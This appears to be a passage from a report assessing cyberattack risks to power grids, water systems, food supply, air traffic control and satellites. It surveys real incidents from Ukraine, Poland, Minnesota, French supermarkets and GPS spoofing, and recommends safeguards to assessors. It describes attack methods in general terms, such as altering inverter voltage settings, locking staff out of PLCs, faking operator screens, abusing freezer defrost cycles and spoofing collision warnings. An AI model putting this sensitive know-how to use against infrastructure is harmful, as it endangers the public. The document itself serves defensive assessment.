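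The investigators' final report, which ENTSO-E (2026) published in March, attributes the April 2025 blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, and generators in Spain that cut their output quickly or disconnected. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes it as the first blackout on the continental grid in which generators disconnected one after another while the voltage rose. Load shedding is a poor remedy for this kind of cascade because disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

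Small solar installations may contribute to blackouts. *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*, a blog summary from World Game Workshop, reports that manufacturers' data showed many inverters disconnecting because of high voltage on the day of the blackout. It adds that small installations can be sensitive to high voltage even when the main transmission network is within its limits. An inverter's voltage settings are therefore nearly as important as its on-off command, because an attacker who changed the settings on many inverters could make another cascade more likely without switching anything off.

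The blackout is evidence that an attacker who chose the right place and moment might need to switch less power than the frequency calculation implies. Finding that moment would be difficult, because an intruder would need data similar to the grid operators', and even the operators did not see the collapse coming in time to prevent it. The investigators' recommendations rely on technology that operators can already deploy, and better voltage control would help whether an accident or an attacker caused the first disconnections.

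### Ukraine, 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into the networks of three Ukrainian companies that distribute electricity to homes and businesses. They used the companies' SCADA control systems to open breakers, switching off 30 substations at the worst-affected company. About 230,000 customers lost power for one to six hours, until staff restored the supply by hand. The attackers also damaged computers and communications equipment, cut the emergency power at an operations centre and blocked a call centre so that customers couldn't find out what was happening.

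The outage was a sustained physical effect, though a small one for the country as a whole. Affected customers went without up to 73 megawatt-hours of electricity, about 0.015% of what Ukraine used in a day. Opening a breaker doesn't normally damage the line or transformer, so staff could close the breakers again once they reached them.

A second attack, in December 2016, cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. In the 2015 attack, people had operated the breakers remotely, but this time malware sent the commands. Attackers could therefore automate the switching well before language models could write code. AI might instead help them understand an unfamiliar substation before they attack it.

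It is hard to know how far the Ukrainian cases apply elsewhere. Much of Ukraine's grid dated from Soviet times and Russian attackers knew its equipment well, which probably made the attacks easier. But staff could still run the substations by hand. At a company that has cut its field staff or doesn't practise manual switching, the same attack could cause a much longer outage.

### Poland, December 2025

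On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers damaged control equipment at at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's national computer emergency team, the attackers targeted the unstaffed substations that connect the farms to the grid. They disabled the controllers that distribution companies use to monitor and command each farm. In two cases they also disabled protective relays.

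The distribution companies lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating. German wind turbines also kept generating in 2022 when an attack on the Viasat satellite network cut their remote links. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation as well, but it cites analyses showing that the grid would have stayed stable at the time even if all 30 farms had stopped.

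The damage at the farms appears to have been at least partly automated. The attackers worked through devices in order of network address, and when an attempt failed, they did not continue to the next address in that part of the network. This looks more like a simple script than an AI agent choosing its next step, though a model could have written the script. Basic precautions also worked. The attackers damaged operator screens that still had the installer's standard password, but failed to get into those with a different one.

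They also attacked two combined heat and power plants, which supply electricity and hot water for heating. At the larger plant, which heats the homes of almost half a million customers, they had been inside the office network for months. They tried to erase its data, but security software blocked them.

The attack on the smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 residents, went further. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how the attackers stopped several PLCs and set passwords to keep staff from restarting them. The steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. Staff began resetting the PLCs and reloading the control programs from backups while the attackers were still in the network. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity, but the reset erased the PLCs' logs and investigators lost some evidence.

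The plant's owner at first blamed contractors who were doing maintenance that day. It reported the shutdown only for information, and CERT Polska treated it as a possible attack because it knew about the others. The owner of a single plant, who didn't know about the others, might well have investigated no further.

Investigators then spent more than three months finding out how the attackers had got in. The heat plant connected to its distribution company over a private mobile network, separate from the internet. The attackers entered that network from a wind farm whose modem was also on it, and the network allowed any device to contact any other. The wind farm's weak security therefore exposed the heat plant, although the two may have been otherwise unrelated. CERT Polska found that this arrangement was common in Poland and believes it is widespread abroad. It advises owners to treat a private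 mobile network they can't check as if it were the internet.

Investigators disagree about who carried out the attacks. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska linked them to a group associated with Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed them, with moderate confidence, to a different group.

### A British generator, July 2026

The British government has confirmed that a cyber incident affected a small electricity generator, but has released few details. Envirotec's *Iran-linked cyber attack reportedly shuts UK energy generator for four days* (2026) quotes the energy minister, Michael Shanks, who called the generator "tiny" and said nobody had lost power. Newspapers reported the other details, including the four-day shutdown and the link to Iranian hackers, but the government has not publicly blamed Iran.

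Cyber Security News (2026) relays reports that the site was a gas-fired plant of roughly 15 MW, a type that runs when demand is high. In the illustrative system above, losing 15 MW would initially lower the frequency by 0.00025 Hz per second, and reserves would cover the loss without anyone noticing. An attacker would need to stop 200 such plants at the same time to remove 3 GW.

Nobody outside the investigation can tell how far the attack got. IT Pro's *Iran power plant closure is a warning to all businesses* says the attackers may have affected the plant's controls, or the owner may have disconnected it as a precaution. In the same article, Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks describes attackers who use AI-generated scripts to find exposed PLCs and then lock the owners out, and says the British case looks similar if the reports are correct. His comparison is an informed guess, and Help Net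 Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed the outage to AI.

Even an intruder who reached one controller might not have been able to damage the plant. An engineer who has worked on plants of this type told Security Magazine that separate systems often run the fuel supply, the turbine and the protective relays, and that many of these systems are not connected to each other.

Small plants may be easier targets because regulators ask less of them. Martin Riley of the security company Bridewell told IT Pro that their operators can fall below the thresholds for critical infrastructure, although the grid increasingly depends on such plants as a group. The British authorities now plan basic cyber requirements for every company licensed by the energy regulator. If 200 plants shared a contractor or a remote-access service, an assessor would have to treat them as a single 3 GW risk, however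 each one was regulated.

The UK Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack* describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" in which the national transmission system fails completely and everyone without a backup generator loses power at once. This is a planning assumption rather than a forecast, and no confirmed attack has caused an outage close to that scale.

### Nuclear power stations

A nuclear reactor's protection system has several channels that measure the same conditions, and it shuts the reactor down if enough of their readings pass a limit. In many designs, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and the protection system cuts their power so that the rods drop in and stop the chain reaction. A power failure also releases the rods, so an intruder who disrupts the electricity to the magnets causes a shutdown rather than preventing one.

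Older protection systems often use fixed wiring and analogue electronics, which nobody can reprogram through a network. Newer ones may use digital controllers that share software. An assessor should therefore look for a backup that works on a different principle and check what can connect to the engineers' workstations.

Cooling is the harder problem. The fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, at first about 6% or 7% of full power, and most existing plants need electricity to run the pumps that remove it. If the grid fails, diesel generators and batteries must supply that electricity. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors shut down as designed after an earthquake, but the tsunami that followed knocked out most of the backup power and three cores melted.

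An attack on the grid can put a nuclear plant under strain even if nobody touches the plant's own controls. Spain took 16 hours to restore power after a blackout in which nobody had sabotaged the control equipment. Recovery would probably take longer if attackers had disabled substation controllers, as they did in Poland. A nuclear operator should therefore check that its diesel fuel would last through a much longer outage than Spain's.

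## Assessing water and food supply

People usually have more time to respond to an attack on water or food than to one on the power grid, because a town may have many hours of water in its tower and shops have stock on their shelves. But the equipment is often easier to break into, because a small town's waterworks rarely has the security of a grid control centre.

The water and food sectors both have many small sites. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of which serve small towns, and a large supermarket chain may have thousands of shops, each with its own refrigeration. These sites tend to use cheap, standard controllers that a contractor sets up. The two sectors share some equipment. According to Water Technology's *FBI issues water infrastructure cyber-attack warning* (2026), the Rockwell PLCs that attackers hit at water utilities in July 2026 are also common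 in food and drink plants. The August warning about Siemens controllers lists both sectors among the most targeted, according to WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026).

Few small operators can pay for security staff. The security company Tenable says small utilities typically have nobody dedicated to OT security, according to Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026). In the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems*, water specialist Bonnie Keeler says every piece of a water system now has its own IT, sensors and monitoring. Many cities have an ageing workforce to maintain these systems and must compete for IT staff.

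Because the sites are physically separate, damage at one doesn't spread to the next. An overflow in one town doesn't drain the next town's water tower, whereas the loss of a big power station affects every generator on the grid. But many sites may share a controller or a contractor, so the number of sites with the same weakness matters as much as the harm possible at any one of them.

### Six kinds of harm

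| Harm | How an intruder could cause it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost pressure | Stopping pumps or closing valves | Water in towers, and staff who can run pumps by hand |
| Overflow | Filling a tank that is already full | Spare volume and an independent level switch |
| Untreated sewage | Stopping a sewage pump or a treatment works | Separate alarms and portable pumps |
| Wrong chemical dose | Changing the speed of a dosing pump | Pump capacity, storage time and sampling |
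| Spoiled food | Stopping refrigeration or turning on heating | Independent temperature alarms and cut-outs |
| Halted distribution | Disabling ordering or warehouse computers | Existing stock, paper orders and other suppliers |

Water pressure keeps untreated groundwater from seeping into cracked pipes. If the pressure drops, groundwater can get in, and the utility may have to tell customers to boil their water even though nobody has tampered with the treatment plant.

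Staff have less time to respond to a sewage failure than to a drinking water failure, because sewage keeps arriving whether or not the pumps work, and pumping stations have little room to store it. In a classic case from 2000, long before AI agents, a former employee of the company that installed the sewage controls in Maroochy Shire, Australia, sent commands to pumping stations by radio. He released about 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks and waterways. Staff at first mistook the attack for equipment faults.

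### What limits a wrong chemical dose

Treatment plants add small amounts of chemicals to drinking water, for example to kill germs or to make the water less corrosive to pipes. A controller adjusts the dosing pump to match the water's flow. An intruder who changed the controller's setpoint could make the dose too high or too low, but several things could keep that change from poisoning a town.

A chemical dosing pump that normally runs close to its full capacity can't deliver much more than the usual dose, whatever the PLC commands. An oversized pump removes this protection. Many plants also feed the pump from a small tank that staff refill by hand, which limits how much chemical can enter the water between refills.

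Treated water then usually flows into a large storage tank and mixes with the water already there, so the concentration in the tank changes slowly. The affected water may take many hours to reach the first customer. Staff can find the problem in that time if the interval between their manual tests is shorter than the delay. If the interval is longer, customers may have drunk the water before staff test it.

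Instruments also measure the water continuously and sound an alarm when a reading is abnormal. If they report only through the compromised PLC, staff may see false readings, as with the level sensor in the tank example. An analyser with its own alarm and its own wire to stop the pump gives much better protection. The alarm needs to cover low readings as well as high ones, because pump capacity does not prevent too small a dose of disinfectant.

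The best-known dosing case may not have been an attack. In February 2021, the sheriff responsible for Oldsmar, a small city in Florida, announced that somebody had remotely entered the water treatment plant's computer and raised the lye setting far above normal. An operator saw the change on his screen and reversed it. Officials said at the time that the water would have taken more than a day to reach homes and that other alarms would have caught the problem.

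Two years later, Oldsmar's former city manager called the incident a non-event and said an employee had probably made the change by mistake. The FBI said it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion. Oldsmar is much better evidence about the safeguards than about hackers, though people still cite it as the time hackers nearly poisoned a town. Whoever moved the setting, an operator was watching, and the city had a day to correct it before the water reached customers.

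There is no confirmed public case of mass poisoning through a network. Even after the July 2026 attacks, officials reported no evidence that drinking water had become unsafe, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*. This is only moderately reassuring, because few of the known attackers seem to have tried to change a chemical dose. The record therefore can't show how well the safeguards would work against one who did.

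### Attacks on water systems from 2023 to early 2026

In November 2023, hackers attacked a controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and staff had to switch to manual operation. The attack was part of a larger campaign. FBI and CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) attributes that campaign to CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and counts at least 75 compromised devices. The attackers replaced the devices' control programs with malicious code that was still turning up in 2026.

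The evidence is thinner for the next case, a water tank that overflowed in Muleshoe, Texas, in January 2024. techyes' *Cyberattack drinking water epa inspection enforcement alert* relays a report by the news site CyberScoop that Russian hacktivists caused an overflow in Texas that month. CyberScoop thought they were probably linked to Sandworm, a group that had attacked Ukraine's power grid. The overflow did not interrupt anyone's supply.

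In a broader warning on 7 April 2026, the FBI, CISA and other US agencies said hackers affiliated with Iran had been disrupting Rockwell controllers in water, energy and local government since at least March. A few victims had lost money or had their operations interrupted. On 22 July, the agencies added Siemens and Schneider Electric controllers to the warning.

The July update also described more skilful attacks. At one site, the hackers loaded an altered program that kept the equipment running but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. The agencies also found that hackers had put false data on operator screens and disabled alarm and shutdown logic, which let equipment enter unsafe conditions without warning. In the tank example, a similar attack could show a false level and disable a float switch that depended on the controller. The hackers had copied the control programs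 before changing them, so they may have had time to study how each process worked.

### The attacks of July 2026

Four days after that update, attackers hit Minnesota. The state's IT agency confirmed that they had affected more than 30 community water systems on 26 and 27 July, according to The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026). A system counted as "affected" if investigators had found malicious activity in its technology, even if its water supply was not interrupted, as Stengle and Tucker (2026) make clear in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant*.

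In Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, the attackers shut down the controls for the well and the treatment plant. The city had to rely on the water in its tower and asked residents to use less for a few hours. Plymouth, which has about 80,000 people, lost its cellular links to two water towers and several sewage pumping stations. Crews kept the system going by hand, and water levels and quality were not affected. South St. Paul and Maple Plain also kept their services running, though Maple Plain declared a local emergency to support its response.

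Michigan also reported attacks on nine systems, all of which were still operating safely, according to Michigan Public's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026). In Coweta County, Georgia, the attackers got into the system and tried to move valves but failed, the head of the water authority told WSB-TV. The Coweta attack therefore reached the access stage but did not change the process.

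Clayton County, near Atlanta, had much more serious trouble. It was perhaps the worst loss of service in the campaign, but its cause is also among the least certain. A pumping station failed in the middle of the night, and the county issued a brief boil-water advisory, according to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*. Some residents had low pressure or no water. Williams (2026), in *Expert says Georgia water system attack highlights critical security deficiencies*, says only that this "may have been" a cyberattack. The utility, which serves more than 250,000 people, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it was still waiting for a report on the cause.

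Federal agencies have confirmed the physical effects only in general terms. The FBI and EPA did not say which utilities in the seven or more states lost pressure or flooded. CISA says the attacks led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation at utilities of all sizes. The attackers mostly locked staff out by changing passwords and network addresses. Worse, at least one organisation discovered that somebody had altered its control programs, after noticing that those at several of its sites no longer matched.

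Many people suspect Iran, but the public evidence is circumstantial. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cyber official, told Stengle and Tucker that researchers would be right "to treat it like it's Iran until proven otherwise". Tenable thinks the timing and methods fit CyberAv3ngers. Engadget's *Cyberattacks hit water facilities in seven states across the US* (2026) describes a memo, seen by Wired, in which a Minnesota intelligence centre said the attacks aligned with the campaign in the April warning.

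Similar methods are weak evidence of a common culprit, because anyone could read the April warning and copy the attacks it describes. Minnesota's investigators could not say whether one group was behind all the incidents there. *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota* (Turan, 2026) reports that they were also considering whether the attackers had disguised their identity. In November, the US homeland security secretary told Congress that Iranian attacks had "historically been localized and caused minimal damage" to poorly protected industrial sites, according to *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Report.az, 2026). Most of what happened in July fits that description, but the similarity doesn't establish who was responsible.

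### The French refrigeration attack

On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers used the normal defrost function of commercial freezers to attack hundreds of French food shops. Ice builds up on a freezer's cooling coils, so the controller regularly stops cooling, warms the coils until the ice melts, and starts cooling again.

The attackers triggered defrosting remotely, and some units reached 50°C. The heat lasted about six hours at Intermarché shops, according to *Hackers heat French supermarket fridges to 50C; causing fires, food losses* (2026). Gulf News' *Hackers raise supermarket fridge temperatures to 50°C in massive cyberattack* relays a report in Le Monde that one shop recorded 80°C. In some cases the attackers also lengthened the defrost cycle by several hours, which delayed the alarms. A controller presumably has to tolerate some warming during a defrost, or its alarm would go off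 every time. Staff arrived in the morning to find the food ruined.

The number of shops known to be affected rose as the chains checked their equipment. Intermarché's owner, Les Mousquetaires, first counted about 150, then at least 300 including its Netto brand. Okezone's *Hacker Retas Pendingin Supermarket di Seluruh Prancis, Kerugian Ratusan Miliar Rupiah* (2026), citing Le Monde, adds about 100 Coopérative U shops, 80 Carrefour supermarkets, 30 Monoprix shops and several E. Leclerc stores, for a total of more than 500. The attack also hit the wholesaler Metro and companies in the meat trade, which may help explain why a French minister later spoke of about 700 sites.

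Even so, most of the cold chain kept working. The attack affected 80 of Carrefour's 6,000 shops, and Monoprix lost refrigeration at about 5% of its sites, so most customers could presumably shop elsewhere. But Intermarché's chief executive estimated that the financial damage could reach tens of millions of euros nationwide, according to NDTV Profit's *France Supermarkets Hit By Cyberattack As Hackers Raise Fridge Temperatures To 50°C* (2026).

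Sources disagree about whether the attack caused fires. Paris prosecutors said it had caused some, according to Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026). Les Mousquetaires knew of smoke from overheating equipment but had no reports of fires at its own shops, according to Eastern Eye's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack that overheated fridges and destroyed food*. Both could be right if the fires were at other chains. If the prosecutors are right, the attack endangered people as well as food, and insurers and fire officers should take an interest in refrigeration controls.

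It is also unclear what the shops had in common that let the attackers in. Much of the equipment came from the Danish manufacturer Danfoss, which said most of the affected products were old models that no longer received updates. It had advised customers to replace them. But E. Leclerc said the attack had affected one of its refrigeration suppliers, and Les Mousquetaires referred to a service provider that managed its refrigeration. Replacing the old models would help if the attackers exploited a flaw in the controllers themselves, but if they went through a contractor's remote access, they might have reached new controllers just as easily.

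France's cyber security agency found a flaw in Danfoss software. The security company Claroty had also published several flaws in a Danfoss refrigeration system in August, when thousands of similar systems were reachable from the internet. *Hackeři zaútočili na supermarkety. Místo krádeže peněz zničili potraviny za miliony* (volny.centrum.cz, 2026) reports this research, but also reports that nobody has confirmed that the supermarket attackers used those flaws. By 13 October, investigators were also looking at equipment from Copeland and Dixell. Prosecutors opened an investigation, and French authorities later blamed a Revolutionary Guards unit. Iran denies the accusation.

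If several makes of controller are involved, buying from more than one supplier would not be enough to protect a chain. Attackers would have to learn more systems, but AI may reduce the effort this takes, as Claroty's exercise with refrigeration equipment suggests.

A simple thermostat that cut power to the defrost heaters through its own wire would probably have prevented the worst overheating, but it would not have kept the food cold. For that, a shop needs a separate temperature alarm that contacts somebody at night and a person who can restart the cooling by hand.

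### When office computers stop the food

An attacker can interrupt food supplies without tampering with freezers or factory machines. In 2021, ransomware at JBS, one of the world's largest meat companies, briefly stopped work at beef plants in the United States and Australia. JBS paid the attackers $11 million. In June 2025, an intrusion led United Natural Foods, the main distributor for Whole Foods supermarkets, to shut down its systems. Deliveries slowed, and some shops had empty shelves. The company estimated that it lost $350 million to $400 million in sales.

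No public account of either case describes an intruder commanding machinery. A modern meat plant or warehouse can stop even when its conveyors work, if staff don't know what to send where. Companies also tend to switch off systems to contain an intrusion. Ahold Delhaize, a Dutch supermarket group, did so in the same week as the French attack. Its Albert Heijn chain couldn't deliver online orders, but its shops stayed open. Nobody has shown a link between the two incidents.

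The French attack destroyed food that was already in the shops, while the attack on United Natural Foods kept good food from reaching them. A thermostat does not help with the second problem. The company needs to know for how many days it could keep taking orders, labelling goods and loading lorries without its usual computers, and the best way to find out is to try it for a day.

Stolen business data can also make a later attack on equipment easier. In June 2026, a hacking group published customer records from California Water Service, which supplies two million people. Hackread's *Handala Hacking Group Claims Breach of California Water Service* (2026) reports that the files also exposed details of the company's network in seven operational areas. An intruder, or an AI agent reading the files for one, could use such details to find the equipment's controls with less work.

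### Farm machinery

Many new tractors and combine harvesters steer by satellite, report their condition to the manufacturer and receive software over a mobile network. Some can also be locked remotely. In 2022, Russian troops took John Deere machines from a dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, but reportedly found them remotely disabled. The feature was put to good use in this case, but whoever controls such a service can immobilise a harvester hundreds of kilometres away.

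No attacker is known to have used a manufacturer's service to disable farm machines in large numbers. The possible harm would depend heavily on the season, because a week without a combine can ruin a crop at harvest but does no damage in January. Farmers can check whether a machine still starts and steers by hand with its data link disconnected. The manufacturer needs to know how many machines one account or update could stop at once.

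A failure in a livestock building may leave less time to respond than one in any field. If the fans stop in a closed poultry shed in hot weather, the birds can die within hours, sometimes much sooner. A farmer who controls the fans through a phone app should also have a thermostat that starts them without the app, and an alarm that doesn't use the same connection.

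## Assessing air traffic control and satellites

An intruder in an air traffic control system can directly control few machines. Controllers can't steer an aircraft from the ground. They send pilots information, such as a heading or a clearance to land, and the pilots act on it. An attacker therefore has to mislead people or leave them without information, and those people have training, procedures and other instruments to check against.

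| Information | If it is missing | If it is false | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance (where each aircraft is) | Controllers space aircraft further apart | A ghost aircraft appears, or a real one appears in the wrong place | Other radars and spoken position reports |
| Voice radio | Crews get no new instructions | A crew may obey an impostor | Other frequencies and published lost-radio procedures |
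| Flight plans, notices and text messages | Departures slow down or stop | A crew may fly the wrong route or wait for no reason | Manual entry and a check by voice |
| Navigation | The crew lose their precise position | The cockpit map shows the wrong place | Inertial instruments, ground beacons and headings from a controller |
| Collision and terrain warnings | The crew lose their last warning | The crew climb or descend needlessly | Controllers and the view from the window |

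### Stopping flights without endangering them

When planning information fails, aircraft usually stay on the ground. In January 2023, a corrupted database file disabled the US system that sends safety notices to pilots. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, attributes the failure to a contractor's error. Departures stopped nationwide for the first time since September 2001, and nearly 10,000 flights were late. Aircraft already in the air continued to their destinations.

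Britain had a similar failure that August. Its flight-plan computer stopped when it received a plan it couldn't process. The backup ran the same software and stopped at the same plan. Controllers had four hours of stored data. After that, staff had to enter plans by hand, and the country could handle far fewer flights. The failure disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 passengers, but controllers could still see and talk to every aircraft.

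Neither failure was an attack, nor was the faulty CrowdStrike update that grounded thousands of flights in 2024. All three suggest that an attacker could disrupt flights without access to an aircraft. Causing a crash would be much harder, because the safe response to missing information is to stop takeoffs. An assessor should score the risks of disruption and of a crash separately.

### Jamming and spoofing

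In satellite navigation systems such as the American GPS, each satellite broadcasts its position and the time, and a receiver works out where it is from how long the signals took to arrive. The signals travel more than 20,000 kilometres and are very weak when they reach the ground. Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, compares their strength to a couple of light bulbs.

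Jamming overwhelms satellite navigation signals with noise, so the receiver can't work out its position and usually reports the failure. Spoofing replaces the signals with imitations, and the receiver may continue to show a position that is wrong.

Hunt reports that spoofing can also affect other aircraft equipment that relies on GPS, including the clocks and the weather radar. It can set off the terrain warning system's "pull up" alarm when the aircraft is at a safe height, and some pilots silence the alarm. Ron Hay, who heads an international federation of pilots' associations, fears that crews are getting used to such warnings and may stop trusting them.

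Interference can also be accidental. *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, from Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), mentions a truck driver who unintentionally disrupted a GPS system at Newark Airport in 2012. It attributes interference around Dallas in 2022 to spoofing. That interference delayed more than 230 departures while pilots used ground beacons and radar guidance.

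### How much interference there is

Hunt quotes an estimate of about 900 affected flights a day worldwide in 2026. That is hard to reconcile with TRT World's *Russian GPS jamming disrupted 123,000 flights over Baltic airspace*, which reports a count by governments in the Baltic region for the first four months of 2025. Their count averages about 1,000 flights a day in that region alone. Interference may have fallen since, but the two figures may also use different thresholds for "affected".

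Counts of reported interference incidents are much lower than estimates of affected flights. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, recorded 36,253 interference events between January 2023 and September 2024, or fewer than 60 a day, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*. The same article gives a separate estimate of 41,000 spoofed flights in one month. One transmitter can affect hundreds of flights, and many crews presumably don't file a report.

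Following one series over time is safer. Latvia recorded 26 cases of GPS interference in 2022, 342 in 2023, 820 in 2024 and 1,276 in 2025, according to bb.lv's *В Латвии сообщили о сотнях GPS-помех в небе* (2026). It recorded 379 in the first four months of 2026, 5% fewer than a year earlier. Interference also occurs outside the regions where it is usually reported. *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands* (Noëth, 2026) describes a disruption on 9 November.

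Latvia's civil aviation agency says flights remain safe because aircraft carry several navigation systems. Inertial instruments, for example, track an aircraft's movements from a known starting point without outside signals. Their position error grows by perhaps a mile or two an hour, which matters little over an ocean but a great deal on an approach between mountains.

### A fatal crash in New Mexico

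In May 2026, an air ambulance hit a mountainside in New Mexico while the US military was jamming GPS in the area, and all four people on board died. WTOP News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026) describes the investigators' preliminary findings. The authorities had warned pilots about the jamming. When the crew lost GPS, a controller gave them headings towards the airport and got the military to stop jamming. The pilots then said they could see the airport and would land visually, so controllers let the jamming resume. The plane crashed shortly afterwards.

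Investigators haven't determined the cause. John Cox, a retired airline pilot, told the Associated Press that losing GPS shouldn't lead to the loss of an aircraft, so something else must have happened too. The crew had working fallbacks, but each required more work from them, before dawn and in mountainous country, and three other aircraft in the area had lost GPS at about the same time. An assessor can't tell from a list of backup systems whether a crew will cope with several of these demands at once.

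### Why aircraft trust unsigned messages

Many aircraft continually broadcast their identity, position, height and speed to controllers and other aircraft. The system, called Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), has no authentication, so a receiver can't verify who sent a message. Its designers wanted any aircraft to be able to read messages from any other, whatever its country or airline.

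Adding authentication now would be difficult. The most common type of message has 112 bits and a typical modern digital signature has 512, so signing every message would make it more than five times as long, on a radio channel that is already crowded. Countries would also have to agree on whose signatures to trust, and airlines would have to refit their aircraft. In the meantime, controllers can compare broadcasts with radar. Primary radar is the most independent check because it detects echoes from the aircraft itself. An assessor should look for airspace where the broadcast is the only source of aircraft positions.

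Text messages between aircraft and the ground have a similar weakness. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (September 2026) warns that somebody could intercept or imitate them and send a false cancellation of a clearance. The two systems that carry these messages predate modern security safeguards, according to *Senator warns FAA over insecure air traffic control links*. A crew can check a message with the controller by voice, but would first need a reason to doubt it.

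### False collision warnings

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that works independently of controllers. IATA's *SIRM Insights* (2025) describes its two levels of alert. A traffic advisory tells the crew that another aircraft is near, and a resolution advisory directs them to climb or descend. *On Perception and Reality in Wireless Air Traffic Communications Security* (2016) points out that controllers may not countermand a resolution advisory. That rule prevents conflicting instructions in a real emergency, but it also lets a false alert temporarily override the controller, who has the best view of the traffic.

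*On a Collision Course* (Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2024) reports the first successful attempt to cause false alerts by radio. Researchers had long suspected that such alerts were possible, but earlier attempts had failed. On a certified aircraft test system, the team made non-existent aircraft appear to be on a collision course. They put the range of such an attack at up to 4.2 kilometres.

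In January 2025, the US agency CISA published an advisory on the findings, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, which describes two flaws. The first lets an attacker make fake aircraft appear and trigger unwanted instructions, and it has no fix. The second lets an attacker impersonate a ground station and switch off resolution advisories, but newer equipment prevents this. CISA concluded that exploiting either flaw requires very specific conditions and is unlikely outside a laboratory. It knew of no attacks that had used them.

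That conclusion may be right about deliberate attacks, but false warnings have reached real cockpits. In March 2025, crews approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received collision warnings when no other aircraft was nearby. Senator Ted Cruz said the Secret Service and the Navy had caused them while testing anti-drone equipment.

The effect of an attack depends on how crews respond as well as on whether the attack works. Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2019), in *Safety vs. Security*, had 30 airline pilots fly a simulator while false data affected their collision warnings, terrain warnings or landing guidance. All three attacks caused disruption, including abandoned landings, avoidance manoeuvres and diversions. In 38% of cases, the pilots switched off the affected safety system. That is a reasonable response to repeated false alarms, but it leaves the aircraft without that system's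 protection against a real hazard. Because the study measured disruption, it can't show how close such an attack would come to causing a crash.

### Ground systems and American modernisation

These radio attacks all need a transmitter within range, and an AI agent on a distant computer doesn't normally have one. AI might help a person write the software, but somebody would still have to put the equipment in place. The computers that handle flight plans and notices are a more natural target for an AI agent, because they resemble the office networks where AI systems have already done well.

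GAO's other 2026 report titled *Aviation Cybersecurity*, published in July, says there have been no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics, an aircraft's electronic systems. GAO evidently doesn't count spoofed satellite signals, which put false positions on cockpit displays every day. The lack of reported attacks is still reassuring about the risk of intruders taking control of an aircraft.

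Of the eight Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) systems that GAO examined for the July report, only one had a current security assessment, according to ClearanceJobs' *Government watchdog warned more needs to be done with commercial airplane security* (2026). For the September report, GAO examined eight systems that depend on radio, and AVweb's *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* reports that seven had no completed risk assessment. Without these assessments, the FAA can't show that the systems are secure, though they may be. The FAA also can't detect all jamming and spoofing in real time, so it investigates after somebody reports a problem.

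Some of the equipment is old enough to fail without being attacked. In April 2025, controllers handling Newark's traffic lost radar and radio for about 90 seconds when a telecommunications line failed. Congress provided $12.5 billion for modernisation that summer. By April 2026, teams had begun to replace copper lines and ageing radars, according to Security Today's *FAA at higher risk of cyberattack given lagging security, transparency, watchdog finds*. GAO lists 50 recommendations as still open, including some on delays to modernisation. New equipment should fail less often, but it may also add connections that the FAA has to protect.

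AI is likely to enter air traffic control through the planning tools that help managers decide how many aircraft to send along a route. A commentator quoted by ClearanceJobs argues that as AI becomes part of this work, an IT outage comes closer to a safety problem. That is plausible, though a bad plan would first cause delays or overload a controller. An assessor should find out whether controllers could still limit traffic safely without the tool, and whether they would notice if its advice were wrong.

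### The four parts of a satellite system

A satellite service can fail in four places, and an attack on one needn't affect the others.

A satellite takes commands from its operator by radio, and nobody can reach it to operate it by hand. Strong authentication of commands therefore matters more for a satellite than for almost any machine on the ground. A US congressional commission reported in 2011 that somebody had completed every step needed to command a NASA satellite in 2008, gaining access but issuing no commands.

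Ground stations send those commands and connect the satellite to other networks. They run on ordinary computers, so an intruder may reach them in the same way as any company's network. User terminals, the dishes and modems at customers' sites, are numerous and often identical, and many accept updates from a central server. Attackers can jam the signals between these parts, and can sometimes spoof them. A single beam can cover several countries, so people far from the intended user can read any traffic that isn't encrypted.

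### The Viasat attack

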